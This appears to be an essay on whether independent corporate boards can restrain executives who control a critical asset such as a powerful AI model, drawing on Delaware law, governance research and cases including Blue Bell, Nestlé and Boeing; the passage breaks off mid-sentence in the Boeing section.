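# Can an independent board check executives who control a critical asset?

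## What a board can do, and why a critical asset makes it harder

A board of directors has legal charge of a company. In the United States, the shareholders elect the board, the board chooses the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company from day to day. This arrangement gives executives wide freedom, but the board can dismiss them. Scholars have long doubted that it works as well as intended. One of the main doubts, which *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) traces back to 1932, is that directors who do not work at a company know less about it than the people who do. The usual name for this gap is information asymmetry.

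The gap matters more when the company holds a critical asset, meaning something hard to replace whose use or misuse affects many people outside the organisation. A powerful AI model is a current example. The organisation that holds the asset and decides who may use it, and for what, is its custodian, but in practice a few executives make most of those decisions. Opinions differ on whether a board can restrain these executives. Some people think it can if its members are independent and have the power to remove the leader. Others think outsiders cannot know enough to do so. A third view is that control belongs to whoever the organisation cannot do without, and that the legal documents matter much less.

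### Powers, duties and the board book

Most of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law is the usual reference. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages a company's business and affairs or directs the people who do. Holders of a majority of the shares can remove directors with or without cause, although they generally need cause if directors serve staggered terms. They ordinarily cannot appoint executives themselves. *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) describes a case in which a Delaware court struck down a majority shareholder's attempt to do so. The board thus has formal authority, the legal right to decide, but whoever has the information often has real authority, meaning effective control over decisions.

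A board may demand any information it needs from management. *Private Ordering and Improving Information Flow to the Board of Directors* (O'Hare, 2019) reports that, in practice, directors learn about their company mainly from the "board book", a package of typically 200 to 300 pages that reaches them a few days before each meeting. The company's lawyer or secretary usually assembles it, and the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to watch, approves it before it goes out.

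A typical large company's board meets eight times a year. About half of large companies report meetings of three to five hours, which adds up to 24 to 40 hours a year. Directors and officers have little organised contact outside the boardroom. O'Hare read the governance guidelines of the fifty largest US companies and found only three that commit the company to arranging informal meetings between them. Delaware's statute does not require officers to inform the board, and O'Hare found the case law unclear. Officers also have ordinary reasons to keep quiet. People dislike delivering bad news, some chief executives regard the board as an obstacle, and a junior manager who writes to a director bypasses their boss.

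The law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, which is sensible because no part-time director could verify everything. But directors also have a duty to monitor, which requires them to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention, and then to watch that system.

Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, applied this duty for the Delaware Supreme Court to Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker. Three people died in a 2015 outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, linked to its products. The case was at an early stage, so the court took its facts from a shareholder's complaint. According to the complaint, management received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, and the board's minutes for 2014 mention none of them. The board had no food safety committee and did not require managers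 to report on the subject, although the company made only ice cream. Strine let the claim proceed. Such claims rarely succeed, because a shareholder must show that the directors made no real effort to set up a reporting system or consciously ignored the one they had.

### Who counts as independent

An independent director is a board member with no job, business or family tie to the company that the applicable rules count as disqualifying. For companies with publicly traded shares, the stock exchanges write those rules. The NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* requires a majority of independent directors, and the board itself must determine that each one has "no material relationship" with the company. Certain ties disqualify a director automatically:

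- a job at the company within the last three years;
- more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company, apart from directors' fees and pensions, in any twelve months of the last three years;
- a current job at a firm whose trade with the company, in any of the last three years, exceeded $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenues, whichever is greater.

Further tests cover close relatives, auditors and executives who sit on each other's pay committees. Nasdaq, the other large American exchange, sets the limit on trade at $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenues, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?* The NYSE exempts a company from the majority rule if one holder or group controls more than half the votes for directors.

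Duchin and colleagues found that independent directors held a majority on about 76% of the boards in their data in 2000 and on 94% by 2005, after Congress and the stock exchanges tightened the rules. But an independent majority doesn't guarantee that a board will check executives. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, notes that eleven of the fourteen directors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, were independent.

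The automatic tests leave out friendship and the looser ties of a shared institution. Tung's example is a lawsuit against directors of the software company Oracle. Oracle asked two Stanford professors to decide whether the suit should go ahead. One of the directors being sued was a Stanford colleague who had taught one of the two. Another had steered millions of dollars in donations to the university, and Oracle's chief executive had given millions and was considering more. The court doubted that the professors could be impartial, but Tung points out that the NYSE's specific tests would not have ruled them out, because gifts to a charity do not count as payments.

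The NYSE's tests also don't account for gratitude. One of Blue Bell's directors, W.J. Rankin, joined the company in 1981 as administrative assistant to the chief executive's father and rose to finance chief. The family later led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. Under the NYSE's employment test, a retired finance chief becomes eligible after three years, but gratitude of that kind lasts longer. The lower court had considered Rankin independent, partly because he had once voted against the chief executive on board structure. Strine disagreed, reasoning that suing someone is more serious than outvoting him. Independence in this sense depends on the decision, so a director who would question a budget may not be willing to dismiss a friend.

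Delaware has since moved closer to the exchanges' checklist. Under a 2025 amendment, if a listed company's board finds that a director meets the exchange's tests, courts must presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which the director is not a party. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can overturn the presumption. The state's Supreme Court upheld the amendment against a constitutional challenge, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026).

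For an AI company, the most serious omission is probably dependence for expertise. A director may have no friends at the company and owe it nothing, but still need its staff to explain what its product can do. In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published two attacks on encryption methods that its researchers had found with one of its own models. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains how the two results differ in how easily they can be checked. Anyone can run the code for the first attack and see whether it recovers secret keys. The second is a subtle gain in speed against a weakened cipher. A computer-checked proof helps, but often only a human expert can confirm that it proves the right theorem. A director without that training has to trust an expert's judgment, and the nearest expert usually works for the company.

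### Other kinds of overseer

A company board is one kind of oversight body, meaning any group whose job is to monitor an organisation's leaders, whether or not it can overrule or remove them. The main kinds differ considerably in their powers.

| Body | What it can learn | What it can decide | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Anything it demands from management; in practice, mostly what management sends | Strategy, large transactions, who is chief executive | Dismissal of executives |
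| Nonprofit board | Much the same | Much the same, in pursuit of a mission instead of profit | Dismissal of executives, with no shareholders to answer to |
| Trust that appoints directors | What its agreements with the company allow | Who sits in some or all board seats | Replacement of its directors; no direct orders to executives |
| Advisory committee | What the company chooses to show | Only what to recommend | Nothing, beyond resigning or going public |
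| Public regulator | What the law lets it inspect or demand | Rules and approvals within its legal remit | Penalties, bans and court orders |

The trust is the least familiar of these. Delaware law lets a company's charter give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and usually only those holders can remove those directors without cause. A trust that holds such shares can shape a board without owning much of the company. But its influence is indirect. Trustees who dislike something the chief executive has done must persuade or replace directors, who must then act.

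A regulator can sometimes see what a board does not. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration visited Blue Bell's Texas plant in 2009 and 2010 and told the chief executive about condensation dripping into or near the food. That was years before the board's first recorded discussion of listeria, though the inspections did not prevent the outbreak. Regulators can also act on a whole product at once. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, US export controls restricted Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, in 2026, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations only after the government approved.

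### Two critical assets in 2026

That model's predecessor shows what makes an asset critical. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not put it on general sale. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time the company had published a model card, the technical document describing a model, without selling the model. Access went to a consortium that included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, along with more than 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic's announcement of the consortium, *Project Glasswing*, the purpose is to give a head start to the defenders of infrastructure that billions of people depend on. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes an allow-list that prioritised companies critical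 to the internet and maintainers of open-source software.

The caution was reasonable, given what the model could do if misused, but it meant that private companies decided who could repair their software early and who had to wait. Both parts of the definition apply, because the decision affected many people who had no dealings with Anthropic, and organisations not on the list could not simply buy an equivalent elsewhere.

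The second case concerns knowledge. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They told the public that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the newest US standards, but they restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. There is a good case for such secrecy, because attackers could use the details before the vulnerable systems were replaced. Still, for some time the leaders of two companies decided who would know about a flaw in security that everyone relies on. The statement does not mention either board, and outsiders cannot tell what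 the directors knew.

Neither advantage depended on a machine that acts in the world by itself. A system that only answers questions can still give its holder a large advantage, because people can act on the answers. If it finds a method for forging a digital signature, employees can carry out the forgery on ordinary computers, and outsiders may never find out that anyone asked. This is plausible. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one of the July attacks, which significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme not yet in production use, and ran in a few hours against a smaller version of the scheme. Whoever learns of a weakness first can also repair their own systems before others do, trade on the knowledge, or say nothing. There is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI misused what they found.

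The market would give a board little help in catching such misuse. At an ordinary company, bad conduct tends to surface eventually as complaints, lost sales or a falling share price, which even badly informed directors notice. Blue Bell's board found out in roughly this way. State health departments detected listeria in the ice cream, the company began a recall, and two days later the board had its first recorded discussion of the problem. Misuse of an AI model, by contrast, may harm people who are not customers and who may never learn what happened to them. If the misuse is profitable, the share price may rise. Customers who object may have no comparable supplier to turn to. Board books do little to correct this, since O'Hare reports that they rely heavily on standard financial measures such as revenue growth and margins.

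Investors' interest in the asset can also give executives conflicting incentives. In September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to persuade Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. The board of such a company hears both messages from the same executives.

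### The four steps of a check

To check an executive, a board must first learn of the problem, then agree that it matters, then act, and the action must hold.

Blue Bell's board had trouble checking management at almost every stage. According to the complaint, it had not learned of the listeria by the end of 2014. By late March 2015 it knew, and the company had recalled products twice, but the directors left the response to management and passed a resolution supporting the chief executive, Paul Kruse. In February 2016 the board voted to remove Kruse as chairman. The proposal came from a director who held five of the board's fifteen votes and had been appointed by a new investor after it rescued the company. After Kruse threatened to resign as chief executive, the board voted again, and every member except that director and Rankin voted to make him chairman again.

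The last step can fail even after a board's vote has settled the matter on paper, which makes it easy to overlook. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, and he was back within days. The rival views of boards differ largely over which step is weak. People who think outsiders cannot know enough expect the check to fail at the start. To help, some of them would have the company host embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists with access close to an employee's. People who think control belongs to whoever is indispensable expect the check to fail at the end, as it did with Kruse.

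A calculation with invented figures shows how the steps combine. Suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time, given that the ones before it have succeeded. The chance that the whole check works is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4096,

or about 41%. A board that is fairly good at everything would still fail more often than not. To succeed 80% of the time overall, it would need to manage each step about 95% of the time. Perfect information, with the other three steps unchanged, would raise the total only to 51%. And if the board's decisions held just one time in five, its overall success rate could not exceed 20%, even if it learned of every problem and acted on each one.

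## The view that an independent board with removal power can check a leader

People who trust boards to restrain executives argue that whoever proposes a plan and carries it out should not also approve it and judge the results. This argument does not require directors to understand the business better than its managers do. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983) gave the idea its standard form in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. They divided a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and measuring the results and setting rewards. They called proposing and carrying out "decision management", and approving and measuring "decision control".

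The same people can safely make and control decisions when they own the business. A shopkeeper who buys bad stock pays for the mistake. When the managers of a large company make a mistake, most of the money lost is other people's, so someone else has to control their decisions. The board is responsible for doing this at the top of the company.

Fama and Jensen supported the theory by looking at which kinds of organisation last. Listed companies, large law and accounting partnerships, mutual insurers, charities and universities differ widely in who owns them, and some have no owners, but almost all have a board at the top to exercise this control. Among organisations funded by donations, the only exception they knew of was the Roman Catholic Church, whose parish councils only advise. They argued that priests' vows and specialised training partly take the place of a board in the Church.

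This is fairly weak evidence that boards restrain executives. It suggests that boards are worth what they cost, but they might be worth it for other reasons, such as advising managers or preparing the next chief executive.

### Why directors might do the job

Fama and Jensen argue that concern for their reputations gives outside directors a reason to challenge the chief executive, even though they own little of the company and meet only a few times a year. Most outside directors are senior people in other organisations, and their careers depend on how others rate their judgment. A board seat lets them show that they are good at overseeing decisions. If oversight fails so badly that another company buys the firm and replaces its leaders, the directors' reputations suffer.

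A group is also harder to corrupt than one person. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003), a survey of the economic research, illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose N directors could steal a sum S and split it equally, each would suffer a penalty worth p for doing so, and any one of them could stop the theft without losing anything. They will steal only if S/N is greater than p. In a made-up case with $10 million to steal and a penalty worth $2 million each, four directors would steal because each would gain $2.5 million, but six would not because each would gain only about $1.7 million.

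The weak point is the assumption that directors lose nothing by stopping the theft. A director who objects may have to do tedious work and offend colleagues, and on a large board each member can leave that to someone else. In separate studies covered by the same survey, Yermack and Wu found that poor performance led to a chief executive's departure more reliably at companies with small boards.

Hermalin and Weisbach point out that a director may also benefit from a reputation for not making trouble for chief executives. They discuss a study by Shivdasani of hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Companies whose outside directors sat on more other boards were less likely to face one. Good directors may get more invitations to join boards and run companies that do not need rescuing, or popular directors may avoid badly run companies. But directors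 may also be popular because they support management, and that support makes the company harder to buy.

Seats on other boards seem to give directors a useful basis for comparison. Chen, Duchin and Fich (2025) found in *Interlocked Benchmarking* that directors judge a chief executive against the other companies in their network. These comparisons help predict which chief executives boards force out, even after accounting for the company's own performance. This matters because management does not control the information about those other companies.

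Fama and Jensen wanted the board to include insiders as well as outsiders. They expected several top managers to be its most influential members, because they know the company best. Each could tell the board about the others' decisions, and the board would protect them from reprisals by requiring its consent before any of them was dismissed. It would also seek information from managers lower down. The original case for boards thus depends on insiders being willing to inform the outside directors, who must in turn be willing to act. A board whose only inside member is the chief executive lacks part of that design, even if all its other directors pass the stock exchange's tests of independence.

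### Do independent boards dismiss failing chief executives?

Researchers judge whether a board is doing its job by measuring how much more likely a chief executive is to leave when the company does badly. They don't just count dismissals, because a board that fired people at random would also have a high count. Hermalin and Weisbach use their own model to explain why independence should matter. In it, a board sees the company's results and can then make the effort to investigate the chief executive's ability further. An independent board is more willing to make that effort, so it is more likely to find a reason to dismiss the chief executive.

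In 1988, Michael Weisbach compared companies whose boards had more than 60% outside directors with companies whose boards had less than 40%, according to Guo and Masulis (2013) in *Board Structure and Monitoring*. CEO departures tracked performance more closely at companies where outsiders dominated, and did not depend on performance at companies where insiders did. The difference between the two groups appeared whether he measured performance by share returns or accounting profit.

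One alternative explanation is that insiders also dismiss bad chief executives but use private information that share prices and accounts do not reflect. Hermalin and Weisbach find this less plausible. Bad news known only to insiders should eventually appear in the company's results, so some link between dismissals and performance should remain. Insiders' careers also tend to depend on the chief executive's.

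A harder problem is telling whether outside directors make a board stricter. Directors who intend to be strict may choose to join boards with many outsiders, in which case adding outsiders to a docile board would change nothing. Hermalin and Weisbach themselves suspected that this was often the better explanation. They thought strictness came from a board's real independence, which tends to accompany a large share of outsiders.

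Guo and Masulis got round much of this problem by using the rules that the NYSE and Nasdaq introduced in 2003 after Enron and other scandals. The rules required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and to put only independent directors on certain committees, including the nominating committee, which proposes new directors. Some companies already complied, and others had to change whether or not their directors wanted to be stricter. The study covers 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009. Guo and Masulis sorted the companies by their boards in 2001, before anyone could react to the rules, and matched those that had to change with similar companies in the same industry that already complied.

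They then estimated the chance that a company would force out its chief executive in the following year. The term of interest in their equation is

δ × (company broke the rule in 2001) × (year is 2005 or later) × (performance),

where the first two brackets equal 1 if true and 0 if not. A negative δ means that, once the rules applied, bad results raised the risk of dismissal by more at companies that had to change than at companies that already complied. That is what they found. The table shows how much the risk rises, in percentage points, when performance falls from the level of a company in the top quarter (the 75th percentile) to that of one in the bottom quarter (the 25th).

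| What the company had to change | Measure of performance | Rise in risk before the rules | Extra rise after the rules, relative to companies that already complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of independent directors | Share returns | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Majority of independent directors | Operating profit | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Fully independent nominating committee | Share returns | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Fully independent nominating committee | Operating profit | 0.65 | 2.1 |

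The details also fit the theory. The effect was larger at companies that had been further from an independent majority. The nominating committee mattered even at companies whose boards were already independent, and it mattered more where the chief executive had sat on it. Directors who need the chief executive's goodwill to keep their seats have a reason to stay quiet. Fama and Jensen thought it natural for managers to nominate outside directors when the system worked well, but these results suggest they underestimated the risk. New rules for the audit and pay committees, which have less to do with choosing directors or chief executives, had no significant effect.

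These changes are large compared with what went before, but dismissal remained rare. Jenter and Lewellen (2020) summarise earlier studies in which the yearly chance of a forced departure was only 2 to 6 percentage points higher at the worst-performing tenth of companies than at the best. A chief executive with very poor results could still expect to keep the job for another year. Some researchers blame weak boards for this. Whatever the reason, a rule that makes boards stricter starts from a low rate of dismissal.

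The same rules also produced less encouraging evidence. Some companies complied by reclassifying existing directors as independent, which the new definition of independence allowed. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?*, the finance scholar Donald Bowen compares these companies with ones that had to replace directors. The companies that only reclassified directors did significantly better afterwards and devoted a 28.3% higher share of their investment to research and acquisitions. Bowen concludes that the departing insiders had taken valuable knowledge with them.

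Bowen's result does not contradict Guo and Masulis's, because the studies measured different things. A new board may be quicker to dismiss a failing chief executive and also worse at judging a research project. If so, the board does check the chief executive, but its weaker judgment of research also does harm, probably more at companies whose work is hard for outsiders to follow.

### What investors think an independent director is worth

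Another way to measure directors' value is to see what happens when a company loses one by chance. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, looked at directors who died suddenly in the United States between 1994 and 2007. A fatal heart attack or plane crash is unrelated to the company's prospects, so a fall in the share price should reflect what investors think the director contributed. Ordinary resignations don't allow this inference, because directors often leave when the company is in trouble.

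In an early draft of *The Value of Independent Directors*, Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen (2008) identified sudden deaths by searching news reports and company filings for all deaths of directors and then checking the causes, since many reports of a stroke or an accident don't include the word "sudden". They excluded deaths from cancer, suicide and complications from surgery, as well as any case in which reports conflicted about whether the death was sudden.

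The final study covers 229 sudden deaths, including those of 108 independent directors. According to a summary published by HKUST (2011), a Hong Kong university, share prices fell by 0.85% on average after an independent director died, or about $35 million for a company of the sample's average size, $4 billion. The fall was larger if the director had chaired the board, sat on the audit committee, or held the swing vote between insiders and outsiders.

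The fall in share price was smaller for directors who seemed less independent. It was 0.16 percentage points smaller for each year the director had served. If the current chief executive had appointed the director, it was 1.8 points smaller, a difference more than twice the average fall. Investors apparently saw much less value in directors appointed by the chief executive they were supposed to monitor.

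Nguyen and Nielsen tested whether investors were reacting to the loss of the directors' talent rather than their independence. Some of the directors sat on several boards. When one of them died, each company lost the same skills, but the director may have been independent at one company and not at another. Independence still had value in this comparison.

Fogel, Ma and Morck (2021), in *Powerful Independent Directors*, ranked independent directors by how central they were in the network of business connections. Share values fell significantly after the sudden deaths of well-connected directors, but not after those of the others. A director with standing elsewhere can probably risk annoying a chief executive, and will find it easier to persuade colleagues. If this is right, counting independent directors overstates the strength of many boards.

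Share prices are limited evidence here because they reflect only what investors believe a director does for them. They also don't show whether investors value the director for monitoring the chief executive or for giving good advice.

### How Nestlé's board removed its chief executive

A recent example of this check in practice is Nestlé, the Swiss food company, which dismissed its chief executive, Laurent Freixe, on 1 September 2025. He had held the job for a year and had worked for the company for nearly four decades. Nestlé dismissed him because he had not disclosed a romantic relationship with someone who reported directly to him, which broke the company's code of conduct.

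According to press reports at the time, the complaint came through the company's whistleblowing channel. An internal inquiry found the allegation unsubstantiated, but staff continued to raise concerns. The board then ordered a second investigation, which the chairman, Paul Bulcke, and the lead independent director, Pablo Isla, oversaw with the help of outside lawyers. That investigation led to the dismissal, and Nestlé named Philipp Navratil as successor the same day.

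The first inquiry found nothing, probably in part because employees were investigating their own chief executive. The second was conducted by people whose careers did not depend on him and who answered to directors who could remove him. The board also needed employees who would keep speaking up after the company had rejected the complaint. Without them, directors could easily have missed the matter, since no sales figure would have revealed it.

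The case is less clear as a test of formal independence, because Bulcke was a former Nestlé chief executive. It was also a fairly easy case, because the directors did not need technical knowledge to judge an undisclosed relationship and the company had someone ready to take over.

### Why better performance is hard to find

The main objection to this view is that companies with more independent boards don't seem to do better, as they presumably should if those boards are better at removing bad leaders. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black 1998, published in a law journal in 2002) was the first large, long-term study of the question. Bhagat and Black measured independence as the share of independent directors minus the share of insiders, and found that companies with more independent boards did no better than others. Companies with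 low profits tended to make their boards more independent, but the study found no evidence that this helped.

Hermalin and Weisbach list several other studies that found no significant relationship between outside directors and profits. Bhagat and Black, among others, still found none after trying to correct for the possibility that struggling companies add outsiders, which would make outsiders look bad.

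In *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance*, Bhagat and Bolton (2013) found that, in data from 1998 to 2007, companies with more independent boards had worse operating performance before 2002 and better performance afterwards. The change coincides with the post-Enron reforms, which might have made independent directors more effective. But that explanation is hard to reconcile with Bowen's finding that companies forced to replace directors were harmed by it. The safest reading is that board independence has no reliable effect on profits in general.

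Defenders of independent boards can reply that profit is the wrong measure of how well a board checks misconduct. Serious misconduct is rare, and profits depend on many other things. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scandal strikes a company once in fifty years and destroys 20% of its value, an average loss of 0.4% a year. A board that prevented half of all scandals would be doing its job extremely well, but it would save only 0.2% a year, which would be very hard to detect among ordinary swings in profits and share prices. Some misconduct is also profitable, so a board that stopped it would reduce the company's profits.

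Opposite effects may also cancel out. If independent directors raise the value of half of all companies by 2% and lower the value of the other half by 2%, the average effect is zero, and researchers who look only at averages will conclude that boards do not matter. Tung finds this explanation plausible, citing evidence from Duchin and colleagues that independent directors help when it is easy for outsiders to learn about the company and do harm when it is hard.

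Studies of particular decisions support defenders of this view, especially where managers' interests conflict with shareholders'. Managers often like to buy other companies, even at a poor price, because it gives them more to run. Byrd and Hickman, whose work Hermalin and Weisbach describe in their survey, found that a buyer's share price fell by 1.86% on news of a purchase if independent directors were a minority on its board, and by only 0.07% if they made up at least half. Another study in the survey found that when a company received a takeover offer, its shareholders gained about 20 percentage points more if most of its directors came from outside.

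I think the reply explains why a useful check might not show up in average profits. But it also weakens some of the evidence in favour of boards.

The studies by Weisbach and by Guo and Masulis tested whether boards react to poor returns, not whether they react to wrongdoing. The case that boards can stop misconduct therefore depends more on theory and individual examples such as Nestlé.

### Profit, takeovers and replaceable executives

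Almost all of this evidence comes from listed companies, and much of it is about how boards respond to poor results. Misuse of a critical asset may never lead to poor results, and these studies don't show how often a board acts against a chief executive whose results are excellent.

Listed companies can also be taken over. If the board fails, a buyer can acquire the shares and replace the leadership, so Fama and Jensen called the takeover market an "external court of last resort." Nobody can do this to a nonprofit, and a company whose votes belong mainly to a trust or its founders is also well protected. Fama and Jensen therefore thought that nonprofits needed different boards, with few or no managers among the voting members and with large donors who serve without pay. Universities have further safeguards. Their trustees are rarely experts in research, so they rely on faculty committees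 and outside reviewers. Senior administrators serve fixed terms, and a review takes place automatically when a term ends, so no trustee has to push for one.

The executives in these studies were also mostly replaceable. Denis and Denis, in work that Hermalin and Weisbach cite, found that performance generally improved after a chief executive left, especially if the board had forced the executive out. That would be unlikely if good successors were hard to find. Hermalin and Weisbach's model predicts that boards are weaker where executives are hard to replace. A chief executive who has done exceptionally well is a "rare commodity" and can bargain for a less independent board. The directors may keep all their legal powers, but they would lose much more by dismissing such an executive.

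## The view that outsiders cannot know enough to check insiders

The studies of dismissals compared boards' decisions with profits and share prices, which directors can see for themselves. But directors learn about most of what happens inside a company only from its executives. Some critics therefore think that even honest, determined directors with no ties to the company can still approve almost everything management proposes, because they don't know enough to choose anything else.

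### Why uninformed directors approve what managers propose

The standard version of this argument is in Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which describes a superior who has formal authority and a subordinate who proposes projects. Their first example is a board and its management.

At the start, all the projects look alike. At least one would be very bad for each side, so neither wants to choose blindly. In this simplified model, each side can put effort into investigating and learns either everything or nothing about the projects.

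If the board learns the facts, it picks the project it likes best, whatever management recommends. If only management learns them, management recommends its own favourite. The board has the right to refuse, but it would then have to choose at random or do nothing, and it expects to do worse either way. So it approves, and management has real authority over the decision.

Let E be the chance that the board becomes informed, e the chance that management does, and B the profit from the project the board would like best. The board's expected payoff is

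E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of investigating.

Alpha (α) measures how closely the two sides' interests agree. It is the fraction of B that the board can expect from management's favourite project.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the board learns the facts 10% of the time and management 90% of the time, and that they prefer the same project in 60% of cases. The board then chooses for itself in 10% of cases and approves management's proposal in 81% (0.9 × 0.9). In the other 9%, neither knows enough to act. In about 32% of all cases (0.4 × 0.81), the board approves a project it would have swapped for another if it had known what management knew.

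The board could investigate more, but this would take directors' time, and managers who expect the board to overrule them have less reason to look for good projects. Aghion and Tirole also explain why directors lose control when they have too many duties or too little time before a decision. For example, directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them usually have to accept it. The board book puts directors in much the same position at every meeting.

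The loss of initiative matters when the board and management are choosing between business plans, but much less when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement. Aghion and Tirole note that closer monitoring in such cases simply makes people behave better.

Their argument also depends on management's proposals being worth approving on average. If some proposals could do serious harm, a director who knows little cannot safely approve everything. Aghion and Tirole discuss an example in which one of three serious projects would lose money and the board does not know which. The board can refuse to approve anything until management proves that its proposal is not the bad one. An uninformed board can therefore still use its formal authority if management can supply evidence that directors can check. If directors have to take management's word, they must either block good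 plans along with bad ones or trust the people they are supposed to watch.

### Why executives may tell a stricter board less

Managers also decide how much to help the directors investigate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains from informing a superior only if β (beta) is greater than e. Here β is the fraction of the subordinate's benefit that survives when the superior decides, and e is the probability that the subordinate knows the facts. Managers therefore have less reason to share information the more they already know. For example, managers who are 90% likely to know the facts would want an informed board only if they expected to keep more than 90% of their benefits under its decisions.

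Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, trace a similar problem to the fact that a board both advises the chief executive and monitors the same person. Their argument has five steps:

1. The chief executive knows things that the directors don't, and they would give better advice if they knew them too.
2. Directors who know more also monitor more closely.
3. The chief executive therefore weighs better advice against a greater risk of interference.
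4. An independent board is a tougher monitor, so openness carries a greater risk.
5. The chief executive may then tell an independent board less than a friendly one, and a friendly board can be the better choice.

Suppose good advice from the board is worth $2 million to a chief executive, and losing control of a decision would cost the executive $10 million. A friendly board that knew the facts would step in 10% of the time, at an expected cost of $1 million, so the executive gains by sharing them. A stricter board would step in 40% of the time, at an expected cost of $4 million, so the executive is better off withholding them. If the stricter board has no other source of information, it never steps in, and the friendly board ends up exercising more control.

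That result depends heavily on the board having no other source of information. At Nestlé, employees kept reporting Freixe's relationship, so the directors did not rely on him to tell them about it.

The theory also fits honest difficulties better than misconduct. A chief executive who is unsure about buying another company may want the directors' advice, but one who is secretly misusing the company's main asset does not, and would probably tell even a friendly board nothing. Making boards friendlier is therefore a doubtful remedy for the problem OpenAI's directors complained of in 2023, that their chief executive had not been candid with them. Having separate bodies advise and monitor, an arrangement that Adams and Ferreira also analyse, would let a chief executive take advice more safely, but the monitoring body would still need its own information.

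### What happened when companies had to add outsiders

If these theories are right, independent directors should do the most good at companies that outsiders can easily understand. Duchin and colleagues tested this using the rules that followed the Enron scandal, as Guo and Masulis did for dismissals. Duchin and colleagues relied mainly on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required the committee that oversees a company's accounts to have only independent directors.

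Duchin and colleagues found in a 2007 draft that 36% of companies did not meet the Act's standard in 2000, and that having to comply raised the independent share of these companies' boards by about 11 percentage points.

Nobody can observe directly how hard a company is for a director to understand, so the study used the forecasts of company earnings that professional analysts publish. It treated a company as harder to understand if fewer analysts covered it, if their forecasts disagreed more, or if the forecasts turned out to be further from the truth. The three measures together form an index, C. The effect of adding independent directors is then

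a + b × C,

where a and b are numbers estimated from the data. If a is positive and b is negative, outsiders help at companies with a low C, help less as C rises, and eventually do harm. Duchin and colleagues found this pattern for all three of their measures of performance. The table gives the published estimates, as Tung reports them, for a 10% increase in independent directors, which is roughly one seat on a board of ten. Tobin's Q compares the market value of a company's assets with the cost of replacing them.

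| Companies | Return on assets | Tobin's Q | Annual share return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter to understand | 1.3% higher | 8.1% higher | 3.8% higher |
| Hardest quarter to understand | 1.7% lower | 15.8% lower | 2.4% lower |

Without the index, the study found no significant effect.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. In every version, outside directors helped where information was easy to get and did harm where it was hard to get. The 2007 draft estimated that a 10% increase in outside directors raised return on assets by 0.0289 in the first case and lowered it by 0.0391 in the second, more than twice the published figures. For an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much boards vary, the draft's estimates were a gain of 0.016 and a loss of 0.022.

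Companies seem to have given little weight to how much outsiders can know when choosing directors. According to Tung, independent directors' share of the board was 2.7% lower at the companies that were hardest to understand than at the easiest.

Tung also doubts that analysts are a good stand-in for directors. Directors can ask for internal documents and question managers, so a company that is obscure to analysts can be fairly clear to its board. What executives choose to tell analysts as guidance also influences the forecasts, and therefore the index.

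The index measures how well outsiders can predict earnings, which is the more serious limitation for a critical asset. A manufacturer with steady profits and many analysts following it could count as easy to understand even if its directors knew almost nothing about how its products might fail.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). The position of the engines tended to make the aircraft's nose rise, so Boeing added software to push it down. The software depended on a single faulty sensor and therefore activated too readily, according to *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Casebriefsco's summary for law students. The software forced the aircraft down in both crashes, and Boeing had not explained it properly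 to pilots or regulators.

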